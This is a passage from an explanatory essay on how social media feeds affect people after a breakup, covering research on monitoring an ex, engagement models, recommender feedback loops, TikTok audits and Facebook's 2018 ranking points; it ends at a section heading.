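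Looking at an ex's profile is also easy to hide. *Facebook use during relationship termination* describes how a site can make an ex's information visible while leaving the person who looks at it almost invisible. Someone who would never watch an ex's house can look through their photos without anyone knowing. Whether people do this depends partly on who ended the relationship, how uncertain they are about the breakup, and whether they think their friends would approve.

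Distress seems to make people look at their exes more. PsyPost's *Study reveals who is more likely to become a Facebook stalker* (2015) reports a study of 431 Facebook users by Jesse Fox and Robert Tokunaga, who found that the people most upset by a breakup were the most likely to monitor their ex. Because these people were already the most upset, it is harder to tell how looking affects them.

For a 2012 study, Marshall asked 464 people, 84% of them women, how often they looked at an ex's Facebook page and list of friends, from never to several times a day. Someone one standard deviation above average in looking tended to be 0.39 standard deviations higher in distress about the breakup, and 0.47 higher in longing for the ex, than an otherwise similar person. These associations are sizeable, given that Marshall had already accounted for personality, contact in person, time since the breakup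 and how upset people remembered being when it happened. But she notes it is just as plausible that distress and longing lead people to look more often.

Staying Facebook friends with the ex was correlated with slightly more longing (0.16). But once Marshall accounted for how often people looked up the ex, along with the other factors, it was associated with slightly less (a coefficient of −0.10). Friends are the most likely to see the ex's posts in their feeds, so this is weak evidence that seeing an ex there need not prolong the attachment if the user isn't also looking up the ex. Marshall suggests that a stream of banal updates may reduce an ex's mystique. However, people who stayed friends reported less personal growth since the breakup, and they may have differed from those who didn't stay friends in ways the survey didn't measure.

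### Active and passive observation

A study of a feed's effects has to separate active observation, which means searching for an ex's profile, from passive observation, which means seeing the ex's posts without searching for them, because the feed can cause only passive observation. Marshall made this distinction in *Social media observation of ex-partners is associated with greater breakup distress* (2026), which reports four studies of 762 people in total.

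The first study followed 194 adults who had been through a breakup in the previous three months and had looked at their ex's Facebook profile at least once. They filled in the same questionnaires twice, six months apart. Dolan (2025) reports in *Social media surveillance of ex-partners linked to worse breakup recovery* that people who looked up their ex more often were more distressed and more jealous in both surveys. Most people's distress had eased by the second survey, but negative mood rose among those who monitored their ex heavily. The link between looking and distress was stronger in people with high attachment anxiety. The study measured only how often people actively looked up an ex, so its findings don't cover posts that appear in a feed.

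The second study was an experiment with 407 adults whose relationships had ended within the past year. Marshall randomly assigned them to imagine looking at their ex's Facebook profile, at an acquaintance's profile, or at their ex in a school or workplace. Those who imagined the ex's profile reported more jealousy than either of the other groups. The difference from the school or workplace group suggests that something about the profile matters beyond being reminded of the person. Random assignment also rules out the explanation that jealous people chose to look. But participants only imagined the profile, including its photos and relationship status, and that may differ a good deal from scrolling past a real post.

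The other two studies, which used daily diaries, are the ones relevant to feeds. In the first, 77 British students who had been through a breakup in the past two years answered questions every night for a week about their mood, whether they had searched for their ex, and whether the ex had turned up in their feed. In the second, 84 Canadian students did the same for ten days, and the apps included TikTok. On days when students searched for their ex, they were more distressed about the breakup, and the added distress lasted into the next day. When they came across the ex without searching, their mood was worse that day. In the Canadian study, students with high attachment anxiety also felt more jealous on days when they saw the ex, whether or not they had searched.

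In *Unfollow your ex*, a McMaster University article (Lawson, 2026), Marshall calls the longer effect of searching for an ex a "next day emotional hangover". According to the article, the photos that upset people most showed the ex happy, attractive or apparently over the relationship, whether or not there was any sign of a new partner. These are ordinary holiday and party photos, so neither the ex nor the platform would have reason to treat them as provocative.

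Lawson's claim that seeing an ex on social media "reliably increases emotional pain" goes beyond what a diary can show for passive observation. A student who feels low may scroll for longer that evening and so be more likely to see the ex. Students who were already upset may also have been more likely to remember seeing the ex when they filled in the diary. The next-day result for searching is better evidence because the searching came first, but a lonely week could make someone both search on Tuesday and feel bad on Wednesday.

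Passively seeing an ex in the feed and actively looking them up probably aren't independent either. If seeing the ex prompts the user to open their profile, the feed is partly responsible for the search and for any distress that follows. If the search then raises the ex's rank, the user has helped cause some of the next day's passive sightings.

Neither Marshall's abstract nor Dolan's account gives the size of any of these effects. The size matters because a dip in mood that students barely notice would be a much weaker reason to criticise feeds than one that ruins their evening.

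A better test would randomly assign some people to unfollow or block an ex and leave others alone, but nobody seems to have published one. Marshall proposed a similar experiment in 2012, in which some participants would stop checking their ex's page for a while, and Dolan still listed a trial of unfollowing as future work in December 2025. Such a trial looks feasible. For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues gave randomly chosen users a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments, and followed 664 people over six weeks. An extension that hid one person's posts could work the same way. Users could still search for the ex, so the trial would isolate the feed's effect. In the meantime, Marshall's advice to mute or unfollow an ex for the first few months takes little effort and seems sensible.

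### What a click tells a platform

A platform records that a user looked at a post, but not the user's jealousy or bad mood. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show why a platform can fail to infer such feelings from users' behaviour, even when its only goal is to make them happy.

Clicking on posts in a feed can be compared to eating potato chips at a party. When a guest eats nearly all the chips, the host has to decide whether to refill the bowl. The guest may have loved them, or may have been unable to stop and hoped somebody would take them away. The host can't tell which from the nearly empty bowl.

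In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and posts arrive one at a time. Each post appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$, which the paper calls the content's moreishness. If it does, the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay.

The reflective self gets an average value of $\bar{v}$ from each post while it is still interested. After each post it stays interested with probability $q$, and once it loses interest it gets nothing more from that session. With every post, the user also gives up $W$, the value of whatever they could have been doing instead.

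A session therefore has two parts. In the first, the reflective self is getting something out of the feed. This lasts for $1/(1-q)$ posts on average, and each is worth $\bar{v}-W$ after subtracting the cost. In the second, the reflective self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps going. This lasts for $p/(1-p)$ posts on average, and each one is a loss of $W$. Adding the two parts gives the average session length $T$ and the average benefit to the user $S$:

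$$T = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad S = \frac{\bar{v}-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if $S$ would be negative. In that case both quantities are zero.

Moreishness adds to the session length and subtracts from the benefit. Here are three feeds with invented numbers, where a post is worth 1.5 on average and costs 1:

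| Feed | $p$ | $q$ | Posts per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 0 | 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0 | 0.923 | 13 | 6.5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.75 | 0.90 | 13 | 2 |

Suppose engineers test the second and third feeds against the original. Both raise the average session from 10 posts to 13, so a platform that measures only session length would rate them equally, even though one makes users better off and the other reduces the benefit they used to get by more than half.

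If the engineers keep making the third feed more moreish, sessions lengthen until they average 15 posts, when $p$ is about 0.83. At that point the user gets no benefit. If the feed becomes any more moreish, the user stops opening the app and session length drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts, often after being among the heaviest users. They prove that when a feed changes only in moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always gives the user no benefit.

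Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. Suppose that in the same example the value of a post rises by 0.04 for every 0.1 added to $p$. The user's benefit then climbs from 5 to 6 as $p$ goes from zero to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when sessions average nearly 19 posts. The platform would see sessions lengthen throughout, with no sign of where the benefit peaked.

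The basic model describes whether a user keeps scrolling. Kleinberg and colleagues extend it to pages where the user chooses among several previews, which is closer to a click. The user looks at the previews in random order and immediately picks the first that appeals to the impulsive self. The reflective self chooses only if none does. If each preview has a 10% chance of triggering the impulsive self, a page of ten will trigger it about 65% of the time. The platform records a click in either case, but the record doesn't show which self made it.

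The paper doesn't mention jealousy or exes. A photo of an ex with someone new seems like a good candidate for a post that appeals to the impulsive self, but that is an interpretation, and the model leaves out some of what Marshall found. Once the reflective self has lost interest, the only harm it includes from an extra post is lost time. It doesn't account for users who are still upset the next day, so it may understate the harm from a painful post. It also assumes that users can accurately judge how much they will get out of a visit, which seems optimistic for someone who has just been left.

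A platform can learn more by looking beyond session length. If sessions grow longer while fewer people open the app, the feed has probably become harder to stop scrolling but no more valuable. Suggesting a break in the feed also helps, because users who are still getting something from the posts will carry on, while many who were scrolling on impulse will leave. Platforms can also ask users directly. Counting visits works better for a whole feed than for one photo of an ex, because a single post's effect on whether users return is too small to observe.

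### The case for trusting clicks

Engagement ranking assumes that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. In the model, this is exactly right when $p$ is zero and the value of each post stays the same, because people then stay longer only if they are getting more out of it. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, the feed with the longest sessions will be close to the best one for the user. They think assuming that all online content is addictive would be as wrong as ignoring the problem.

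People can have good reasons to look at an ex, too. They may share children or friends, or be wondering whether to go to a party. Seeing that an ex has moved on can end months of hoping, which for some people would be worth one painful evening. Breakup videos could also help someone feel less alone. An expert quoted by Wolfe thinks a stream of them is more like ripping off a scab "time and again", but they could help some people and hurt others, or do both to the same person in different weeks.

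Kleinberg and colleagues assume, as they acknowledge, that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones. But a man who insists he no longer cares about his ex and still opens every photo of her may be wrong about himself, and his clicks may be better evidence of what he wants than his answers are. Many users would resent a platform deciding to overrule their clicks for their own good.

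These are good reasons not to ignore clicks. But a ranking system uses a click to decide what to show next, and real interest in one post doesn't always mean that someone wants to see more like it. A woman who opens the announcement of her ex's wedding probably wants to know whether it's true, but once she knows, she may not want to see the honeymoon photos.

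## How does one click turn into a feed full of similar posts?

When a woman opens the announcement of her ex's wedding, the platform records one click. Her feed may then show honeymoon photos and breakup advice because of a feedback loop: the posts she sees influence what she does, and the system learns from her behaviour what to show next. Feeds have at least three such loops, which are easy to confuse because they all produce more of the same posts.

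In the data loop, a ranking model learns only from the posts it has shown. A topic that fills more of the feed gets more clicks, which lead the model to show it more, even if the user's tastes never change. In the mood loop, the posts also change the user. Someone sad watches sad videos, which keep them sad, so they watch more. In the posting loop, people who post notice which posts get a response and make more like them.

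Fixing one feedback loop can leave the others running. Even if engineers corrected every bias in the model's data, the feed would still show breakup videos to a user whose mood leads them to watch little else.

### The data loop

Suppose, with invented numbers, that posts related to an ex fill 2% of the slots in a user's feed. The user clicks on 40% of them and on 15% of everything else. After each round, the platform divides the next round's slots between the two groups in proportion to the clicks each received.

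Out of 1,000 slots, the ex-related posts get 20 and earn 8 clicks. The other 980 posts earn 147. The ex-related posts have 8 of the 155 clicks, or about 5%, so they get about 5% of the next round's slots. If $s_t$ is their share in round $t$, then

$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1-s_{t+1}} = \frac{0.40}{0.15} \times \frac{s_t}{1-s_t}$$

The odds multiply by 2.67 each time, so the share goes from 2% to about 5%, 13%, 28%, 51% and 73% in five rounds.

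The user's interest in the ex doesn't grow, and they click on 40% of these posts throughout. The share keeps growing because the platform counts clicks without adjusting for how many posts from each group it showed. If the user clicked on both groups at the same rate, the odds would multiply by one, and a group that started with more slots by chance would keep them.

Real ranking models estimate a probability for each post instead of dividing slots by click counts, so the example exaggerates. But they still have plenty of data on the topics they show and very little on the rest.

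Several things can slow the growth. Each row below changes one thing about the example:

| Version | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No brake | 2% | 5% | 13% | 28% | 51% | 73% | Nearly all |
| Boredom | 2% | 5% | 11% | 19% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Diversity cap | 2% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Random exploration | 2% | 5% | 9% | 18% | 30% | 43% | 69% |
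| "Show less" button | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | Nearly all |

In the boredom row, the click rate on ex-related posts starts at 40% and drops by one point for every percentage point of the feed they fill. Their share stops growing at 25% of the feed, where the user clicks on them no more often than on anything else. This limiting effect would be weak for a user who doesn't tire of looking at an ex.

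The diversity cap limits ex-related posts to 10% of slots, however tempting they are. To apply the cap, the platform has to recognise these posts, including the photos that mutual friends upload.

For exploration, the platform fills a fifth of the slots at random from a pool in which 2% of posts are ex-related. This slows the growth in ex-related posts but doesn't prevent it. Exploration can even start a loop, because a user whose feed has no ex-related posts can't click on one until a random slot shows it.

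In the last row, the user presses "show less" on one in twenty ex-related posts and each press cancels two clicks, but the share still reaches 40%. If each press cancelled five clicks, ex-related posts would score the same as everything else and stay at 2%. The user can't see how many clicks a press cancels on a given platform.

How much an ex posts also limits the loop, since three photos a week can't fill most of anyone's feed. To grow much further, the loop has to spread to similar material, such as strangers' breakup videos, which TikTok has in enormous quantities. Breakup videos are therefore more likely than an ex's own posts to keep multiplying in a feed.

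Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) gave an early formal treatment of the data loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They use "algorithmic confounding" to mean that a record of clicks mixes what users like with what an earlier system showed them. A model trained on that record can fail to distinguish the two.

The researchers tested the effect on simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes, adding ten new items at each step. Each user chose items based on their appeal and their position in the list, with the $n$th position weighted by $n^{-0.8}$. An item in tenth place therefore had to be about six times as appealing as the item in first place to be chosen over it. The researchers compared common recommendation methods with a random ordering and with an ideal system that knew everyone's true tastes.

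When the systems retrained repeatedly on behaviour they had already influenced, users' choices became more alike, but users didn't get more out of them. The users who lost most, relative to the ideal, were those whose choices had become most like other people's. The same feedback also causes a separate effect, in which one person's feed fills up with one topic. Chaney and colleagues also warn that testing a new model on old logs favours models similar to the one that produced the logs, so even careful tests can miss the problem.

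### The mood loop

Chaney and colleagues held tastes fixed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let them move. In their simulation, a user has an interest $\mu_t$ in an item at time $t$, and clicks on it with probability $p_t = 1/(1+e^{-\mu_t})$. A click raises the interest by a small amount $\delta$, and ignoring the item lowers it by the same amount. The average change each time the item appears is therefore

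$$\delta p_t - \delta(1-p_t) = \delta(2p_t - 1)$$

When $\delta$ is positive, an interest that the user acts on more than half the time tends to grow, and a weaker one tends to fade. The researchers call a user's interests degenerate if they eventually move arbitrarily far from where they started:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty} \lVert \mu_t - \mu_0 \rVert = \infty$$

"Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems" proves that, under mild conditions, a user's interests degenerate, or drift without limit from where they started, if the system shows the same item endlessly. The paper calls the change in the user's interests an "echo chamber" and the system's narrow selection a "filter bubble". Either can happen without the other. In the paper's model, the system mostly controls how fast the user's interests degenerate.

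Jiang and colleagues simulated different systems picking five items at a time over 5,000 steps. Interests degenerated faster when the system had perfect information about the user than when it had to learn from clicks, because a more accurate system shows fewer items that don't strengthen an interest. Interests degenerated most slowly with random recommendations, but they still did so eventually. Adding randomness to an accurate system could also speed up the degeneration, by revealing the items to which the user's interest responded most strongly.

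The most reliable protection in the model is to limit how many times each item appears, which requires a steady supply of new items. But an "item" in the paper can be a whole category. If someone is drawn to the topic of breakups, a hundred new breakup videos count as a hundred showings of the same item. The simulations used invented users, and the result depends on clicks strengthening interest. Some clicks, perhaps including the one on the wedding announcement, satisfy that interest instead.

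Wolfe's report on breakup videos illustrates what a mood loop might feel like. Jasmine Barnett, a 27-year-old accountant from Atlanta, ended a relationship, and within days breakup videos had replaced the comedy and fitness clips on her TikTok. She welcomed them at first. A few weeks later she wanted to move on, but her feed was full of weeping women and tarot readers offering insights into her ex. She tried several times to block these videos, but they kept coming back, and she felt they were keeping her depressed.

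Jason Salem spent hours a day, mostly on Instagram and YouTube, watching creators who promised to fix his relationship and videos about attachment theory. He thinks this prolonged his grief. But Ana Ruiz said the videos on Instagram helped her see the flaws in her relationship and cope with losing it. Neither of them can know how they would have felt without the videos.

Barnett's complaint also fits another explanation, that her interest had fallen and her feed hadn't yet adjusted. In Creative Collaboration's article on breakups, the data scientist Kristine Snyder describes a trade-off between stability and responsiveness. A feed that reacted strongly to every change would shift sharply after one stray click, while a feed that relies on months of history will be slow to reflect a breakup or a recovery. Unlike a feedback loop, which keeps producing the data that sustain it, this kind of lag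 fades as new data arrive.

A feed can also change users' habits. The Washington Post collected TikTok watch histories from 1,100 users, covering about 15 million videos over six months. An excerpt in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?* says that TikTok was effective at getting even its heaviest users to swipe and watch more. Online Journalism Awards' *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'* also describes users increasing their use during the study. This rise is consistent with the feed and users' habits reinforcing each other, but neither account mentions a comparison group, and without one it is hard to know how much the feed contributed.

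### What TikTok says it does about repetition

TikTok's *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (December 2021) gives breakup videos as an example of content that can "inadvertently reinforce a negative personal experience". The company said it was testing ways to avoid a series of similar videos about sadness, breakups or extreme dieting, which might be "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters".

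It already had a rule against recommending two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound. That rule does little to prevent a run of breakup videos, since different people can post them with different music.

Grover and Wang, two TikTok executives, later described a more direct method. The system looks for repeated themes among the videos it is about to recommend and replaces some of those videos with ones about other topics. The themes they list include sadness, extreme exercise and dieting, but not breakups, although a video of someone crying over an ex might count as sadness. They also announced a refresh button that makes the feed behave as if the user had just signed up. Refreshing doesn't change which accounts the user follows, including an ex's.

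Neither statement says how many sad videos the system allows or how often it makes a swap. Barnett had her trouble around 2024, more than two years after TikTok first mentioned breakups. Her experience as one user suggests that the measures didn't catch every case, but it can't show that they failed in general. TikTok declined to comment for Wolfe's article.

### How quickly a feed narrows

Outsiders can't inspect TikTok's model, so researchers create automated accounts with a chosen interest and record what the feed shows them. In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave twelve accounts an interest in gaming, twelve an interest in food and twelve an interest in both. They used a language model to check each video's description and hashtags against the account's interest. If the video matched, the account watched it again, liked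 it and followed its creator.

On average, TikTok began to recommend clearly more gaming videos after gaming accounts had watched about 66 videos, and clearly more food videos after food accounts had watched about 140. If a video lasts 20 seconds, that is 22 minutes of viewing for gaming and 47 for food. Over the whole experiment, 67% of the videos gaming accounts saw were about gaming, and 52% of those food accounts saw were about food. The accounts saw fewer new hashtags as the matching content increased, though some variety remained.

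These accounts sent much stronger signals than most people do. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used weaker signals in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. Their accounts searched for a topic and watched 25 of the results, then watched any matching videos in the feed and skipped the rest. Of the next 200 videos, 44.5% were on topic for cooking and for sports betting, and 38% for fitness. For accounts that skipped everything, the figures were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% for each of the other two topics.

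For someone like Barnett, the more useful part of the study is about getting out of a feed full of similar posts. Kaplan and colleagues recorded the data an account sent to TikTok and replayed it from new accounts, giving them the same viewing history. They could then make these copies behave differently and compare the results.

In a first test on cooking, 30.5% of the next 200 videos shown to clones that kept watching cooking videos were about cooking. The share was 16% for clones that skipped cooking videos, and 4.75% for clones that watched each one and then marked it "Not Interested", about the same as for accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. So TikTok's button can work very well, but users have to find it in the share menu or by pressing and holding the video.

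The researchers then ran fifteen longer trials, five per topic. "Not Interested" was more effective than skipping in ten, and the two were about equally effective in the other five. After showing disinterest for 200 videos, some accounts went back to watching the topic. In 11 of 15 trials, those that had been skipping then got significantly more of it than accounts that continued to show disinterest. For those that had been using the button, this happened in 5 of 15 trials.

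Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, though TikTok did not bring back the old interest by itself, because these accounts had begun watching the videos in full again. The trials had no new account that started watching the topic at the same point, so they can't show whether the old history made the interest return faster. Still, someone who has spent two weeks skipping breakup videos could see them return after watching a few on a bad night.

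#### Topics that didn't take over

Feeds respond differently to different interests. For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026), Pecher, Tuna and colleagues ran 68 automated accounts in September 2025 and January 2026, for up to 16 days each. The accounts liked, bookmarked and fully watched videos that matched their assigned interests. Most accounts combined an interest in cooking with a position on a contested topic: vaccines, climate change, the flat-earth theory or US politics.

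TikTok personalised much more strongly for cooking than for the contested topics, except US politics. For vaccines and climate change, the balance shifted towards the neutral videos, even though the accounts engaged just as readily with the contested ones. A feed that simply amplified whatever provoked people would be expected to shift towards the contested videos. TikTok may be limiting these topics on purpose, or it may have more cooking videos that it expects people to enjoy.

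On US politics, by contrast, TikTok reinforced the interest and drifted towards videos opposed to the right, which Pecher and colleagues think may reflect events at the time. Some audits around the 2024 election had found a drift to the right. Either the feed had changed or the difference came from the audits' methods. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) suggests caution about both the feed's stability and the methods. When its researchers reran tests in early 2025, more than three and a half years after the original study, they had trouble reproducing the work and saw different behaviour. An audit of TikTok is probably best read as evidence of how the feed behaved at the time.

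Findings on YouTube have reversed in a similar way. Pecher and colleagues describe early studies in which chains of recommendations led to more extreme videos, and more recent ones in which they led to mainstream content. One large study of YouTube Shorts started from videos about the South China Sea dispute and Taiwan's presidential election, and the recommendations quickly moved to entertainment and other non-political topics. Recommendations also don't always follow the user's interests. *AutoLike* (2025) cites research on how YouTube in Ethiopia can recommend sexual content to people who searched for harmless things such as a television show.

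Researchers have studied Instagram the least, although people are more likely to follow an ex there. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* found no audits of Instagram. In Analyse & Tal's Danish project *What the tech giants don't want you to know*, 219 people donated more than 17 million data points about what they had viewed, but most of the data came from TikTok and YouTube.

#### Real people's feeds

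Donated data can show what happens to people, whose interests are less consistent than a program's. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) carries a Washington Post analysis of nearly 900 US users from the same donation project. For each video on a topic, the Post counted how many of the user's previous 50 and next 50 videos were on that topic. It then compared cases where the user watched at least 90% of the video with cases where they skipped it.

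Undoing the effect of watching one video about cats or politics took 1.3 skips on average, and 2.2 for one about mental health. At those rates, someone who watched ten mental health videos would have to skip about 22 others to get back to where they started, compared with 13 for cats. Watching clips about romantic relationships also made mental health videos more likely to appear, which suggests how a feed might move from breakups to depression.

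TikTok called the method incomplete and said it didn't reflect how its system works. The comparison has a weakness, because nobody randomly assigned users to watch or skip. Someone who watches one video about anxiety to the end is probably in the mood to watch the next one too, and those later views also affect the feed. Part of the stickiness the Post measured may therefore come from users continuing to watch similar videos.

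### Telling a loop from an existing interest

Kaplan and colleagues programmed their accounts to watch cooking videos. When TikTok filled the accounts' feeds with cooking, it had correctly identified a preference that existed before the first video. This is how personalisation is meant to work, and it doesn't require a loop. The result can't demonstrate a mood loop, because the programmed accounts had no moods.

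The audits also show less runaway growth than the invented example. The automated accounts kept engaging with the same topics, yet gaming and food levelled off at between half and two thirds of the feed. Variety rules, exploration and a limited supply of matching posts presumably all help to curb the growth.

Researchers could test for a data loop by running two accounts that behave identically but receive different early recommendations. If the feed tracks interest, both accounts should end up with much the same mix of posts. A lasting difference would show that recommendations depend partly on what the feed recommended earlier. Researchers could set this up fairly easily by cloning accounts.

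Baumann and colleagues programmed some TikTok accounts to respond in the same way to gaming and food, but the feed settled at about 49% gaming and 18% food. Gaming may have gained an early lead and kept it because of the clicks it received. But accounts interested only in gaming also got more matching videos than accounts interested only in food, so TikTok may instead have had more gaming videos to offer, or been better at matching them to users.

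A mood loop is harder to detect because the researcher has to measure the person as well as the feed. A randomised trial like the one suggested for hiding an ex's posts could limit breakup videos for some people who had just split up. If the people with unrestricted feeds stayed preoccupied for longer, the videos would be sustaining their interest. If both groups recovered at the same speed, the feed would mostly be reflecting how they already felt. No such trial seems to have been published.

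Slow recovery doesn't prove that there is a loop. In a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who worked with the Post on related research, says that mental health videos may linger in feeds because users only want to engage with the topic sometimes. If people often skip such videos on Monday and watch them on Thursday, a skip is weak evidence that they have lost interest, and a model that gives it little weight is predicting correctly. But the same model may keep recommending the videos to someone who has lost interest for good.

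### The posting loop

Ranking also affects the people who make posts, because it determines how many others see each one. Suppose 1% of viewers like each post. If a feed shows an author's angry post to 2,000 people and their calm one to 1,000, the angry post gets 20 likes and the calm one gets 10. The author may conclude that people prefer the angry post, even though viewers liked both at the same rate.

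*How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether likes and shares teach people to express outrage. The researchers defined moral outrage as anger, disgust or contempt at something that violates a person's morals, together with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a program to recognise it using 26,000 hand-labelled tweets, then applied the program to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users.

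When a user's outraged tweets got twice their usual number of likes and shares per tweet one day, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. The analysis accounted for how much people tweeted and for the response to their other tweets. The effect was smaller for people who had been tweeting for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

Brady and colleagues argue that a small effect can add up over time and across a network. It probably can, but a 2–3% rise that follows a doubling in likes compounds daily only if the likes keep doubling. The Twitter data also can't establish what caused the change.

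They therefore ran two experiments on a simulated Twitter, with 120 people in each. Participants first scrolled through twelve tweets from their supposed new network. For half the participants, nine of the twelve expressed outrage, and for the other half none did. Everyone then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible.

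In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants in both groups chose them more often as the trials went on. On the first trial, before anyone had received a like, people who had scrolled through outrage in their feed preferred the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while the others leaned towards the neutral one. Those who had seen the outrage then learned less from likes, probably because they had less left to learn.

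In the second experiment, likes favoured whichever style was normal in the network, and people in the neutral network learned to post neutral tweets. The posting loop therefore doesn't require anger. Users learn what the feed and its audience reward, so a platform that rewarded calm posts should get more of them.

Participants in the experiments may have paid more attention to likes than ordinary users do, and they chose from ready-made tweets instead of writing their own. Brady and colleagues measured what people expressed rather than what they felt, and they didn't vary a ranking algorithm. They showed that feedback can teach people to express outrage, but the claim that ranking causes such feedback rests on other research, which found that outraged posts attract more engagement.

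Readers may also overestimate how outraged other users are. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people how outraged they felt about tweets they had just written, then asked others to judge the same tweets. The readers saw more outrage than the writers reported. If new users copy what seems normal, they may be copying a level of anger that few people in the network feel.

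Breakup videos may be going through something similar. Jeff Guenther, a therapist with nearly three million TikTok followers, told Wolfe that "the less qualified you are, the better your breakup content tends to be", meaning that it gets more engagement. He tries to move viewers past the stage of grief in which they hope the ex will return, and he sees other creators encouraging that hope. Guenther competes with these creators for attention, so he isn't a neutral witness. But if false hope does get more views, a creator can learn to promote it just by checking which videos did well, much as publishers adapted when Facebook changed its ranking formula.

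## What happened when Facebook gave points to comments and angry reactions?

Publishers were adapting to a formula, introduced by Facebook in January 2018, that gave posts points for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which included comments, reactions, reshares and likes. This is the best-documented case of a company choosing what its feed rewards, because in 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents. Facebook had already changed the points several times by then, so the documents describe how the feed used to work.

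### The fall in comments

During 2017, Facebook users commented, liked and reshared less and less. Hagey and Horwitz's September 2021 Wall Street Journal article, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, describes a fear inside the company that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. Users had also been writing fewer original posts for years, and nothing the company tried had reversed this. One data scientist later wrote that the teams studying the problem "never really figured out why metrics declined". In the end, they partly blamed the amount of video and other professional content in the feed.

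In public, Facebook talked about well-being. Its December 2017 post *Hard Questions* linked people's health and happiness to the strength of their relationships. A month later, Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favour interactions with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching content was worse for people than interacting with each other, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

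Both motives seem to have been real. In an internal training video, an employee mentioned an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, then added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. The second point fits Cunningham's view that companies care most about retention.

### How Facebook set the points

Facebook had little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like. To decide, it surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN article from October 2021. People cared more about who they were interacting with than how. Many put a low value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

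Facebook also looked at experiments in which some posts received a few extra likes or comments. It used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after each kind of feedback. A comment's points therefore partly reflected how much comments encouraged people to keep posting, which isn't the same as how much anyone enjoyed reading them.

In the first half of 2018, a like was worth 1 point. A reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry", was worth 5, as was a reshare without added text. A "significant" comment was worth 30. Metz reports that a reply to an event invitation was worth 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz report 5 or 30 depending on the reply, but they agree on the other values.

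Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The number was 0.5 if they only belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

To be significant, a comment needed at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words, so "You are a complete idiot" would qualify but "Congratulations!" would not. But even a comment consisting of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes until Facebook changed the rule in 2020, according to the Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021).

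Suppose a friend posts a photo of a new puppy, and a news page posts an article that starts an argument. The numbers of interactions are invented, but the points are Facebook's from early 2018:

| Interaction | Points each | Puppy photo | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 40 (40 points) | 40 (40 points) |
| Reactions | 5 | 6 "love" (30 points) | 30 "angry" (150 points) |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 2 (10 points) | 10 (50 points) |
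| Significant comments | 30 | 4 (120 points) | 20 (600 points) |
| Total before closeness | | 200 | 840 |
| Total after closeness | | 200 | 252 |

The responses to the puppy all come from friends, so assume they count in full. The people arguing about the article are all strangers to each other, which cuts its total by 70%, but it still scores higher than the puppy. Even if the angry reactions were worth nothing, the article would win by 207 points to 200. Most of its points come from the 20 comments, and the formula gives an insulting comment as many points as a kind one of the same length.

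Facebook used points like these to judge how the feed was doing and to weight its predictions when ranking posts.

### Did it work?

In tests from August 2018, MSI slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. It therefore succeeded on the measures that had worried the company, although neither newspaper account gives the size of these effects.

Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on Facebook declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz describes a later research note that listed time spent looking at the News Feed among the measures that rose. Both could be true if people spent longer in the feed and less time elsewhere on Facebook.

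The benefits varied by country and didn't all last. In April 2018, Facebook found that MSI was reducing daily use among people with Android phones in India. By the end of September, it had identified 11 countries where it combined MSI with more video. In early 2019, its ranking team concluded that MSI was no longer effective at increasing how often people opened the app.

In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users also said the quality of their feeds had got worse. But one internal memo found that users considered posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those shared by distant acquaintances, so favouring friends seems to have been sensible. The problems came mainly from rewarding comments and reshares.

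### Publishers and parties change what they post

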